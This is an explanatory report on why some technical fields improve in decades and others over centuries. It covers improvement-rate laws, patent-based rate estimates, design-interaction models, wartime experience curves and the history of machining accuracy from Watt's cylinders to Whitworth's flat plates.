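# Predictors of whether a technical field advances decade by decade or century by century

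## How pace and distance are measured

People reach some technical goals within a few decades of first stating them, while others take centuries or are still out of reach. Knowing what predicts the difference matters to anyone who funds research or plans around its results. Two especially hard questions are whether a field speeds up as it nears its goal and whether anyone can tell in advance how near it is.

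The inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Nuclear electricity, by contrast, became two or three times more expensive after its first commercial plant opened in 1956.

A field's pace is how fast its performance improves from year to year. Its distance is how much its performance must still improve to reach the goal, counted in factors of ten where a measure exists. For example, a battery that must store a thousand times more energy per kilogram has a distance of three. Nearness means a short remaining distance, whether or not people in the field know it is short. A field is decade-paced if its remaining distance shrinks substantially within ten to thirty years, and century-paced if that takes about a hundred years or more.

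### From a yearly rate to a waiting time

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. Researchers have since found the same kind of growth, mostly much slower, in technologies that have nothing to do with computing. Performance rises by roughly the same percentage every year, which gives the law

Q(t) = Q0 · exp(k·t)

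where Q0 is performance at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the improvement rate. On a chart of the logarithm of performance against time the law is a straight line, and k is its slope.

The waiting time follows in two steps. A goal that lies D factors of ten away requires performance of Q0 · 10^D, so the wait T must satisfy exp(k·T) = 10^D. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives k·T = D · ln 10, and since ln 10 is about 2.3,

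T = 2.3 · D / k

With D equal to one, this is the tenfold time: the years a technology needs to become ten times better.

Researchers usually measure k for a technological domain, such as batteries or milling machines. A domain includes all the devices or processes that use one body of knowledge to serve one function. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that the rates measured by then ranged from 3% to 65% a year. They attribute this range to differences in how strongly a device's components depend on one another and in how performance scales with design dimensions such as size. The domains in the last column below come from a list of 28 measured rates in Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*.

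| Improvement rate k | Yearly multiplier | Tenfold time | Time for six factors of ten | Measured domain near this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 77 years | 461 years | Electric motors (3.1%) |
| 12.5% | 1.13 | 18 years | 111 years | Passenger aircraft (12.2%) |
| 25% | 1.28 | 9 years | 55 years | Photolithography (24.0%) |
| 65% | 1.92 | 3.5 years | 21 years | Optical data transmission (65.1%) |

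The yearly multiplier is included because k is a continuous rate, which understates the percentage gain over a full year. The difference hardly matters at 3%, but a k of 65% nearly doubles performance each year.

Small differences in k make large differences in the wait. A goal six factors of ten away takes about 345 years at 4% a year and 38 years at 36%, which is roughly the measured rate for computer processors. At slow rates, even an error of one percentage point matters, since the same goal takes over a century longer at 3% than at 4%.

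The distance to a goal matters as much as the pace of progress. Batteries have improved at about 7% a year in energy stored per kilogram. If that rate held, doubling the storage would take ten years and multiplying it by a thousand would take 99, so the same field would be decade-paced or century-paced depending on the goal.

So a long wait alone does not show that a field is slow. A field that improves at 2.3% a year and has one factor of ten to go needs a hundred years, and so does a field that improves at 23% a year and has ten factors of ten to go. After twenty years, the slow field has become about 1.6 times better and the fast one about a hundred times better, but each has covered a fifth of its distance. Someone judging by visible progress would wrongly expect the fast field to arrive first.

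### Measuring the rate

To find k, a researcher first has to choose a measure of performance. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) look for a measure of the domain's function that includes what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar cells. They then collect values from different years and fit an exponential curve. In *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Triulzi and Magee (2020) fit the curve only to record-breaking values. Where a series is long enough, they also use only values after 1976, to match the period their patent data cover.

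Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* that the logarithm of performance followed a straight line against time in all 28 domains they examined. In the later set of 30, the line accounts for between 73% and 99% of the variation. Some of the series have few data points, however. The one for milling machines has six values between 1939 and 2012.

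The meaning of a rate also depends on the measure used. For milling machines, the measure is horsepower divided by the size of the machining error, so doubling the power raises the score as much as halving the error. A distance on this combined scale is therefore a poor guide to the distance from a goal that concerns only accuracy.

The law describes the past better than it predicts the far future. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of past changes, the expected squared error grows roughly as τ + τ²/m. The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term, which dominates over long spans, comes from error in estimating the drift. They tested the formula on 53 technologies by making forecasts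 from past dates, using only earlier data, for up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew as the formula predicts. At the longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the data there were sparse.

Nobody has tested the formula over a century, but for solar modules, with 33 years of data and costs falling about 10% a year, it implies that the typical error in a hundred-year forecast would equal some thirty years of progress. This estimate assumes the underlying rate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond note that the history of computing, where improvement has sped up, suggests that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. A wait of 345 years is therefore best read as a description of the present pace and is of little use for predicting a date.

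Progress is also less smooth than the curve. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million product records for electronic components to track the best available values of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the best value improved by a factor of at least about 1.26. Of the episodes of advance, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the gain on average, though this is partly because each window had to start with a jump. Even so, a long-run rate doesn't show whether progress came in many small steps or a few big ones. Adding information on products and competing manufacturers to the record of past advances did not improve M'Hamdi and Jeong's forecasts of the next jump across 204 capabilities.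 A field that has stood still for several years may be stuck or may be a year away from most of a decade's progress, and its k will be the same in either case.

### A survey of 1,757 domains

Long performance series exist for only about thirty technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate improvement rates for nearly all other technologies.

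The three researchers began with about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Patent offices file inventions under both an American classification and an international one, and the researchers treated every overlap between an American class and an international class as a possible domain. For example, patents listed under combustion engines in both systems form one domain. They discarded overlaps smaller than chance would produce, assigned each patent to the largest overlap it belonged to, and dropped domains with fewer than 100 patents. This left 1,757 domains containing 97% of the patents.

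The rates are estimated from patent citations. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Earlier work on the 30 measured technologies had found a correlation of 0.8 between the average centrality of a domain's patents and the logarithm of its improvement rate. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to those 30 technologies and used it to estimate a rate for each of the 1,757 domains. Centrality runs from 0 to 1 on their scale, and an increase of 0.1 in a domain's average multiplies its estimated k by about 1.9.

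By this method, most technologies improve slowly or moderately. More than 60% of the domains have a rate below 12.5% a year, and 82.7% have a rate below 25%. The mean is 19.2%, much of it due to a minority of very fast domains, largely in software and telecommunications. Only 201 domains exceed 36.5%, the estimated rate for integrated circuits, and 134 fall below 5%. The slowest domain is mechanical skin treatment (devices for removing hair and wrinkles), at 1.9%; candles improve at 2.8%. The fastest is the management of computer networks, at 228.8%, which amounts to a tenfold improvement every year.

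The figures at the top of that range are less reliable than those in the middle. The fastest technology among the 30 used to train the method improved at 65% a year, so any higher figure is an extrapolation. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which describes the published version of the survey, gives a range of 2% to 216% and names a different domain as the fastest. The exact ranking of the fastest domains therefore means little. Rates that high are still plausible, since Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the price of a given AI benchmark score falls 13-fold each year.

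### How long a wait slow progress can explain

The bottom of the range is more useful than the top for distinguishing decades from centuries. If the estimates are right, even the slowest of these domains, at 1.9% a year, becomes ten times better in about 120 years. Nearly all of them (all but 134) improve by at least 5% a year, which makes them ten times better in 46 years or less.

The same formula shows how far away a goal must be to take a century to reach. At 5% improvement a year, it must be more than two factors of ten away. At 12.5%, it must be 5.4 factors of ten away, an improvement of about 270,000 times, and few people set themselves such a target. When a goal on a measured curve has taken several centuries, it must usually have been very far off at the start, because slow improvement alone rarely makes a short distance take that long. A goal that took centuries may instead have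 been on no measured curve.

Some evidence suggests that the true floor is lower than 1.9%. Triulzi and Magee list observed rates beside estimates from a close variant of the same patent method, and the estimate is too high for each of the eight slowest technologies. The estimate for electric motors is 7.7%, compared with an observed 3.1%, and for permanent magnets it is 17.9%, compared with 4.8%. Among faster technologies, the errors run in both directions. The estimate is 102% for electronic computation, compared with an observed 33%, and 12.4% for genome sequencing, compared with 29.3%. Hybrid corn, measured in bushels per acre, improves at an observed 1.2% a year, which is below the survey's minimum. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about 192 years.

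The estimating formula is also an exponential, which is always positive, so it cannot return a rate of zero or a decline, though both occur. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because cost data were available, and set aside 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement. They separately discuss the price of coal, which has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. The waiting-time formula has no finite answer for a technology like that. These series measure cost, and as Farmer and Lafond point out for electricity, a technology can get cleaner or safer without getting cheaper. Even so, one in five is a large share to show no significant improvement in cost, and a survey built on patents would have missed it.

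The survey is also limited by selection, since it covers only patented technologies, and for most of them nobody has checked the estimated rate against performance. Benson and Magee observe that the law does not allow patents on some discoveries, such as Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and that firms keep other inventions secret. The 100-patent minimum removes small fields, some of which may be new and important. A more serious problem for this report is that a domain enters the survey only after people have made something work well enough to patent variations on it. Goals that people pursued for generations without a working device leave few patents and no performance series. The survey is therefore poor evidence about how long it takes to get a first working technology, though it is good evidence about how fast working technologies improve. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical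 Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) recommends caution and suggests measuring progress in detail for a random sample of the domains. This is a sensible way to find out whether the estimates are accurate, but it would not add the failed efforts that the survey leaves out.

### Goals that lie on no curve

The waiting-time formula needs a continuous measure of progress and a known distance, and a price target provides both. The International Energy Agency projected a cost of 17.7 cents a kilowatt-hour for solar electricity in 2013, and the US Department of Energy had earlier set a target of 5 cents. The projected cost was about 3.5 times the target, or a little over half an order of magnitude. Solar modules were getting cheaper by 10% a year, and closing the gap at that rate would take about 13 years. It would take somewhat longer in practice because the other costs of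 an installation were falling more slowly.

Other goals are either reached or not. A theorem, for example, cannot be 60% proved. Atomically precise manufacturing, which means building large and complex products while controlling where each atom or molecule goes, is also such a goal until somebody builds a first working system. One can usually find some quantity that grows in the meantime. For instance, computers can check a conjecture about whole numbers for ten times as many cases every few years, but this exponential growth does not necessarily bring a proof any closer.

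Knowing the remaining distance is separate from having a good measure of progress. A mathematician who has reduced a theorem to a finite list of cases can count those that remain, even though the theorem stays unproved until the last one is settled. A field can also have an excellent measure and still not know what it lacks, as happened in early aviation. Engineers could chart engine power per kilogram, and combustion engines follow a well-behaved curve going back to 1896. But Basnet and Magee recount that many would-be aviators never identified the key problem, which was control. The Wright brothers recognized it by comparing flying to riding a bicycle, where the rider has to actively control the machine. Extrapolating the engine curve would have given a precise figure only for the part of the distance that depended on engines.

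When a goal has neither a measure of progress nor a list of what remains, past records can be used at most to estimate a hazard rate, the chance that someone solves a still unsolved problem in a given year. At a constant 1% a year, the average remaining wait is a hundred years no matter how long people have been trying, so the rate doesn't show when a solution is close.

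## Why some technologies improve faster than others

Of the 28 technological domains with long performance records, the fastest, optical data transmission, improves 21 times as quickly as the slowest, electric motors. One explanation for such gaps is the design of the devices, especially how many other parts an engineer must rework after changing one. Another is how much money and labour people put into each field. The design explanation has the better-developed theory and modest statistical support. Money and labour probably matter more than several researchers in this area allow, but their comparisons could easily miss the effect.

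### How interactions slow a technology down

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a technology as a set of components whose costs add up to the total cost. A component can be a part or a process step, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one component also changes the cost of any others that depend on it. The interaction parameter d is the average number of components affected by changing one, including the one changed.

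Improvement in the model comes from trial and error. In each attempt, an inventor

1. picks a component at random,
2. identifies the d components whose costs depend on it,
3. draws a new cost for each of them at random, and
4. keeps the new versions if together they cost less than the old ones, and otherwise discards them.

The arithmetic is simplest when d is 1. Suppose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the present cost is C. A random draw is below C with probability C, and a successful draw saves C/2 on average, so the expected saving per attempt is C²/2. Halving the cost cuts this expected saving to a quarter, because each attempt is half as likely to succeed and a success saves half as much.

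When d is larger, an attempt succeeds only if d new costs add up to less than the old total. The chance of this is proportional to C^d, so with d at 4, halving the cost makes success sixteen times rarer. The saving from a success is still proportional to C, and multiplying the two gives

dC/dm = −B·C^(d+1)

where C is the present cost as a fraction of the starting cost, m is the number of attempts so far, B is a constant and d, in the exponent, is the interaction parameter. The left-hand side is the change in cost per attempt. Dividing both sides by C^(d+1) and integrating from a starting cost of 1 gives

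C = (1 + B·d·m)^(−1/d)

After many attempts the 1 inside the brackets hardly matters, and cost falls roughly as m^(−1/d).

A hundredfold increase in attempts therefore cuts cost about a hundredfold when d is 1, tenfold when d is 2, and threefold when d is 4 (the fourth root of 100 is 3.2). When d is 4, a hundredfold reduction would take a hundred million times as many attempts. The total number of components does not appear in the exponent, so a device with thousands of parts can still improve quickly if changing each part affects few others.

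The exponent −1/d is a special case of −1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve one component on its own. The calculations above set γ to 1. Historical cost records often give an exponent of about −1/3, which means that γd is about 3. But McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that γ is hard to measure independently, so a slow technology might have tightly connected parts or parts that are individually hard to improve. They also note that a knowledgeable designer should do better than random draws, and that real inventors sometimes reorganise the whole design, which the model holds fixed.

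### From attempts to yearly rates

Measured performance curves run against time, and nobody records the number of attempts. The two fit together if attempts multiply by a constant percentage each year. With m growing as exp(g·t), cost falls as exp(−g·t/d), which is steady exponential improvement at a rate of g/d. Basnet and Magee build their theory on this step and add a scaling factor A:

k = A · (1/d) · g

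Here k is the domain's improvement rate and g is the growth rate of a pool of ideas that every domain can use.

In this model, the pool of ideas grows exponentially because inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. In a simulation, every idea takes part in one pairing a year on average, and a quarter of the pairings produce something new. The pool then grows by an eighth each year, so its exponential growth rate, g, is about 0.118. This value is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real g. Benson and Magee provide some support for the assumption that domains share a pool, reporting that about 90% of the patents a typical domain cites come from outside it. If g is the same for every domain, differences in how fast domains improve must come from A and d.

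The scaling factor, A, describes how strongly performance responds to a change in some design dimension, usually size. For a transistor whose features have length s, switching speed is proportional to 1/s, and the number of transistors that fit on a given area is proportional to 1/s². The product of the two gives computing power per unit of volume, which is proportional to 1/s³. A is therefore 3 (the minus sign in the exponent is dropped because smaller is better). Shrinking the features by 10% raises performance by 37%, and halving them raises it eightfold.

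Machines that work better when larger gain much less from changes in size than those that work better when smaller. The capacity of a blast furnace grows with its volume while its cost grows roughly with its surface area, so output per dollar rises only in proportion to its length (A = 1). Real furnaces behave much as this predicts, with a doubling of capacity raising the cost by about 60%. Combustion engines do no better, because larger engines benefit from losing proportionally less heat through their walls, and this benefit diminishes as the engine grows. There are also physical limits to size. *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) points out that wind turbines cannot keep improving by getting taller until they are a thousand kilometres high.

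Basnet and Magee explain differences in d by drawing on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared machines that carry power with chips that carry information. Power passes efficiently between components only if their impedances match (impedance is roughly a component's resistance to whatever flows through it), so an engineer who changes one component must usually adjust its neighbour. Chip designers deliberately make the impedances very different so that they can alter one component without disturbing the rest. They can tolerate the inefficiency because the signals carry so little power. Designers of high-power machines must also spend much of their time controlling heat and other side effects, and limits on weight and size lead them to give one part several functions.

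The two factors could plausibly explain why integrated circuits improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Scaling accounts for a factor of about three, and the rest would follow if d were a little over twice as high for engines. For the whole range of measured rates, Basnet and Magee suggest that d might run from 1 to 6 and that A is three or four times higher for chips than for typical machines. Together, these ranges allow rates to differ by a factor of 18 to 24, which barely covers the observed spread, and only if the fastest domains have both a high A and a low d and the slowest have the reverse. The range for d is also a guess. Basnet and Magee say that a real test of scaling would need reliable values of A for at least ten domains, whereas they compare only two.

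### Looking for interactions in patents

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, used the wording of patents to measure d. The obvious method is to ask engineers which components affect which and record the answers in a table called a design structure matrix, but Basnet and Magee found only one such table for a domain with a known improvement rate.

Basnet and an intern read 60 patents from five domains, including batteries and wind power, and listed 30 words that tended to appear where an inventor described one part or function causing trouble for another. After further counts they kept six: *prevent*, *undesirable*, *requirement*, *failure*, *disadvantage* and *overcome*. They rejected *problem* because about four in ten of its uses did not concern such interactions. They then counted the six words in the opening sections of the 100 most-cited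 patents in each of 27 domains, adjusted for text length, and compared the counts with the domains' measured rates of improvement.

In the theory, k is proportional to 1/d, so the rate should rise with the inverse of the word count. The correlation between them is 0.56 (p = 0.002). If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. Twenty random groups of 14 domains gave correlations between 0.41 and 0.81, so the result does not depend on any single domain.

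Milling machines, which cut metal with a rotating tool, fit the theory well. In the list that Barry and colleagues reproduce, they improve by 3.4% a year, the second-lowest rate of the 28. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about 68 years. Their patents have the fifth-highest count of interaction words. CT scanners, MRI scanners and 3D printers have some of the lowest counts and improve by 37% to 48% a year.

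Other domains fit badly. Aircraft have the highest word count but a middling rate of 12.2%, perhaps because people writing aircraft patents have reason to mention failure whatever the value of d. Superconductors have one of the lowest counts but improve at only 9.5%. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates, and the word counts measure interactions only indirectly. The test makes it more likely that interactions slow technologies down, but it provides little evidence on whether the rate varies as 1/d.

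### Which features of patents go with fast progress

Benson and Magee tested ten hypotheses about what distinguishes fast-improving domains, using a feature of the patents in 28 domains to test each one.

| Feature of a domain's patents | Idea behind it | Correlation with k | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations received within three years | Early importance | 0.76 | 0.000003 |
| Average date of the patents they cite | Use of recent knowledge in a new field | 0.72 | 0.00002 |
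| Average age of the patents they cite | Use of recent knowledge | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average year of publication | Newness of the field | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Total citations received | Importance | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Share of citations that arrive within three years | Quick uptake by others | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| Share of patents with over 20 citations | Major inventions | 0.38 | 0.043 |
| Number of patents | Effort | 0.33 | 0.085 |
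| Share of citations to scientific literature | Closeness to science | 0.20 | 0.303 |
| Share of citations to other domains | Breadth of knowledge | 0.11 | 0.567 |

The last three were not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Benson and Magee were surprised that closeness to science failed, and repeated the test on only the 100 most-cited patents in each domain. They found a correlation of almost exactly zero. Science may still matter a great deal, since it can reach inventors through education or personal contact, which leave no citations. The poor result for breadth was less surprising, because earlier studies of individual patents had also found little.

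Early citations are the best single predictor of how fast a technology improves, but they reflect that speed more than they explain it. In a fast-moving field, inventors soon build on each other's latest patents, whatever makes the field fast. Benson and Magee reject the idea that the citations themselves cause progress. Early citations are still useful for forecasting. Together with average publication year, they account for 64% of the variation in improvement rates, and the strongest measures kept their correlation with those rates when calculated from patents up to twelve years older.

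The method works least well for slow fields. Benson and Magee (2016), in *Using Enhanced Patent Data for Future-Oriented Technology Analysis*, applied the formula to 15 technologies and estimated annual improvement rates of −10.2% for nuclear fusion and −10.7% for food engineering. Neither field is declining nearly that fast, and they conclude that the formula cannot distinguish between very slow technologies. This is partly because the formula gives higher estimates to domains with newer patents. If a domain's patents were ten years younger on average and nothing else changed, its estimated rate would rise by about 15 percentage points.

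Changes in how companies patent can also distort the estimates. For hybrid corn, Barry and colleagues found that the patent-based estimate agreed with field trials only when they left out patents filed from 2008 onwards, after seed companies had changed how they patented. For a field suspected of advancing century by century, these predictors can therefore show that progress is slow but are of little use for estimating how slow.

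### Whether effort sets the rate

Because the number of patents in a domain correlated weakly with its rate of improvement, Benson and Magee compared inventions and scientific findings to a rising sea. They are equally available to every domain, but each domain's physical character determines how much it can use. Basnet and Magee go further and list it as a known fact that a domain's level of effort is not important for its rate of progress.

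Technologies with more patents or research spending do not always improve faster. MRI scanners have fewer patents than milling machines (1,778 against 2,315) but improve 14 times as fast. Combustion engines have over 19,000 patents and improve at 5.7% a year, while industrial 3D printing has 251 and improves at 37.6%. In the three industries that Magee compared, yearly research spending rose between 1965 and 2004 from $125 million to $28 billion for integrated circuits, from $150 million to $9 billion for turbines, and from $150 million to $51 billion for drugs. Over that period, drugs had the largest growth in spending but improved by less than 1% a year, compared with 4% for turbines and 35% for integrated circuits.

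Magee also doubts that research spending causes progress, even where the two are correlated. Better products bring in more revenue, and companies spend part of it on research, so high spending may be a result of fast improvement. He similarly questions whether Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy that held because the chip industry believed the forecast and organised itself to meet it. More than forty other technologies improved exponentially without anyone having forecast it, and Magee asks whether a similar prophecy about batteries in 1965 would by now have produced one that fits in a hand and can power a car for 300 miles.

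All this shows that money cannot make turbines improve as fast as chips. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that effort hardly matters. With only 28 domains, the measured correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.63, which includes the 0.56 that counts as support for the interaction theory. The number of patents is also a crude measure of effort, since it depends on how broadly a domain is defined, and Benson and Magee accept that the measure may be at fault. According to MIT News, the later survey of 1,757 domains also found that patent numbers were a poor guide to the rate of improvement. But the survey estimated its rates from patents, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

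The interaction model predicts a weak link between the level of effort and the rate of improvement, even though all progress in the model comes from effort. Suppose two fields have the same d, but one has always made ten times as many attempts each year as the other. If attempts grow at the same yearly rate g in both, the two fields improve at the same rate. The busier field reaches every goal 2.3/g years earlier, or about twenty years earlier if g is 0.118, but a comparison of their rates would show no effect of effort.

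In this model, the rate of improvement depends on how fast effort grows. A field that suddenly makes ten times as many attempts will at first improve ten times as fast, because its stock of past attempts builds up ten times as quickly. After ten years, the rate is only about 1.4 times the original, though the field keeps its earlier gains. This assumes that ten times as many people can make ten times as many useful attempts, which is optimistic if each attempt has to wait for the results of the last. Basnet and Magee also assume growing effort, with inventors trying more combinations each year as the pool of ideas grows. They acknowledge that exponential progress could not otherwise continue, but deny that the effort has to come from within the domain.

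### Experience curves and the Second World War

A much older body of research ties progress to activity within a field. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright showed that the cost of an aircraft fell as a power of the number already built, a relationship now called an experience curve. In a typical case, each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. At that pace, a tenfold reduction takes a little over ten doublings, or nearly 1,300 times as much production. The curve has the same form as the interaction model, with items produced in place of attempts.

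If experience drives costs down, a government can make a technology improve faster by buying more of it, but if costs fall with time regardless, waiting would work just as well. Ordinary data seldom show which explanation is right, because production in a successful industry usually grows exponentially, and cost then falls exponentially with time under either theory. Falling prices also attract buyers, so production may rise because costs have fallen.

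Magee and colleagues also fitted experience curves to their 28 domains, using patents to measure effort, and fewer than half of the curves fit as well as the time trend. The time trend held even in domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They concluded that time is the better guide when many successive designs are involved, and that experience curves may better suit a single design made in a single factory. However, patents are not a measure of production, so these poor fits are only limited evidence against experience curves based on production.

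World War II offers a cleaner test of whether production experience lowers costs, because the US government ordered weapons to win the war, not because they had become cheap. Production of different goods rose and fell with military need, which let Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. They studied many more products than earlier studies had and found that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

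This is the best evidence here that effort within a field lowers costs, and it rules out the view that costs fall simply because time passes. But it covers only a few years, and the interaction model also predicts that unit costs will fall after a sudden increase in attempts, such as a surge in orders. The evidence therefore does not show that a permanently larger programme would improve faster for decades.

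The gains on particular products did not make industry as a whole more efficient either. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944 and was still lower in 1948 than in 1941. Both findings can be true, because a factory can learn to build bombers more cheaply while the sudden switch to building them disrupts the rest of the sector. Together they suggest that a crash programme speeds up progress on its chosen products but causes losses elsewhere that those products' cost curves don't include.

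### Whether a rate lasts

Measured rates of improvement have been fairly durable. Benson and Magee observed that many of the faster domains they studied had kept improving at the same pace for more than 35 years, and that none had slowed appreciably by 2015. Predictions of a levelling-off have often been premature. When Magee fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises and then flattens, to the data in Moore's original article, the curve levelled off at less than 10,000 components. By 2008 the actual figure was about a billion.

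However, these records over-represent technologies that kept improving. Benson and Magee suggest that people keep developing, patenting and studying a technology mainly if it improves faster than its rivals, so the steady improvement of 28 surviving technologies is weak evidence of how often a new field stalls.

The theory allows for at least two kinds of stall. In one, a field runs out of ideas to combine. Basnet and Magee ran a version of their simulation in which no new idea could use the same basic principle twice. Ten principles then allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow about a million. Once these are used up, progress stops until science supplies another principle. When the simulation started with five principles and gained new ones slowly, the pool of ideas grew intermittently, at 3.9% a year instead of 11.8%. When it started with twenty, the slow supply made no difference over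 the period simulated. Basnet and Magee liken the intermittent growth to the centuries of halting progress before the late eighteenth century, but they chose the starting numbers for convenience and cannot check them against history.

A field can also stall because its effort stops growing. Suppose d is 3 and a field has made the same number of attempts every year for twenty years. Halving the cost again takes eight times as many attempts in total, which means another 140 years at the same pace. If attempts had kept growing at 11.8% a year, the field would have halved its cost in under twenty years. So a field can go from advancing decade by decade to century by century just because its funding has levelled off, without meeting any physical limit.

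A technology's cost can fall in sudden jumps when one component is much harder to improve than the others. In most real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component improves whenever an attempt succeeds on it or on another component that affects it, and its rate of improvement depends on the easiest of these routes. Over the long run, the slowest-improving component limits the whole technology. McNerney and colleagues simulated several seven-component designs 50,000 times each. When four components tied for slowest, the cost fell fairly steadily. When one component was much harder to improve than the others, it gradually came to make up most of the cost, which stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply on the rare occasions when an attempt succeeded.

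The one-year bursts that M'Hamdi and Jeong found in electronic components look much like this, although the timing of product launches could also explain them. Engineers may be able to end a long flat stretch by redesigning the bottleneck. In the model, the long-run rate of improvement doubles if changing the bottleneck disturbs two components instead of four.

Without such a redesign, each attempt during a standstill has the same small chance of success as the one before, so how long the standstill has lasted doesn't help predict when it will end.

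## How machining accuracy grew from 1776 to the nanometre

Milling machines improve at only 3.4% a year on a measure that combines power and accuracy, but machining as a whole has become more accurate over such a long period that the total gain is large. In 1776 the leading machine for boring large cylinders left errors of about a millimetre. By 2019 the makers of lenses for printing computer chips were working to about two nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), which is 500,000 times finer. Accuracy improved by an average of 5.4% a year, with unusually fast gains late in the twentieth century.

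### The cylinder that Watt could not get made

James Watt thought of the separate condenser, his main improvement to the steam engine, in 1765, and then spent about ten years failing to build a good full-sized engine. According to Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916), the main trouble was steam leaking past the piston. One 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch (9.5 mm) wider in one direction than in the other, and Watt stuffed the gaps with cork, oiled rags and old hats.

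The engineer John Smeaton designed a boring machine in 1769 for an ironworks that made cannon. Its cutters sat at the end of a long, light bar with no fixed support at the far end, so they followed the crooked shape of the casting. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson tried a heavier bar that ran through the cylinder and was supported at both ends, which kept the cutters in a straight line. Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that the error in a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson's works was everywhere less than the thickness of an old shilling, about a millimetre. Relative to the cylinder's width, the error had shrunk roughly 25-fold.

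Roe judges that metal-cutting equipment in 1775 was hardly better than in the Middle Ages, and that most of the change to essentially modern machine tools came between about 1800 and 1840. The central figure was Henry Maudslay, who made his name building tools for a London lock maker, Joseph Bramah. Maudslay developed a practical slide-rest, which holds a lathe's cutting tool in a mechanical guide instead of the worker's hand. One of his lathes from about 1800 survives at The Henry Ford, an American museum, whose *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* gives its accuracy as several thousandths of an inch, or around a tenth of a millimetre.

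### How a workshop gets beyond its own tools

Copying alone reduces accuracy. *Methods of Machine Shop Work*, an American textbook from the early twentieth century, describes how errors grow in a workshop. A milling machine cuts gears with the help of a dividing head, a device that turns the gear blank in equal steps. Three parts of the head have small errors, and these add up in some positions, so the gears are less accurate than any of the three parts. If a lathe fitted with these gears cuts a new screw for the dividing head, the next set of gears will be even less accurate. Cutting also adds errors by bending and heating the metal.

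To escape this, a workshop needs a method whose result does not depend on the accuracy of earlier work. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth published the basic one, for flat surfaces, in 1840. It takes three iron plates, a hand scraper and some paint:

1. Smear plate A with paint and rub plate B against it. The paint marks the high spots on B, and the worker scrapes them off. After repeating this, with the paint sometimes on one plate and sometimes on the other, A and B touch everywhere. They match, but one may be domed and the other hollow.
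2. Set B aside and scrape plate C until it matches A, leaving A alone. B and C now have the same error.
3. Put B and C together. If both are hollow, the gap between them is twice the error of either. Scrape both by equal amounts until they match.
4. Scrape A to match C, compare A with B, and carry on around the set until any two of the three plates match.

A little algebra shows why the result must be flat. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane at points that meet. Two plates touch everywhere only if each bump on one meets an equal hollow on the other, so that a + b = 0. Any curve can satisfy this for two plates. With three plates, a + b = 0 and a + c = 0 together mean that b = c, and b + c = 0 then forces all three to be zero. (The worker must also turn the plates between comparisons, or a matching twist could survive.)

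According to the textbook, a person could do this in the wilderness as well as in the best machine shop. The process needs no existing flat surface, and it keeps improving the result until the paint can no longer reveal an error. Whitworth may not have been the first to use it. Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020) notes that he trained in Maudslay's workshop, where flat reference plates were already in use.

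A similar check works for right angles. Suppose a worker's square is 0.01° too wide. If the worker cuts three corners of a metal rectangle to fit it, each is 0.01° too wide, so the fourth must be 0.03° too narrow. When the worker tries the square on the fourth corner, the mismatch is 0.04°, which is four times the original error and easier to see.

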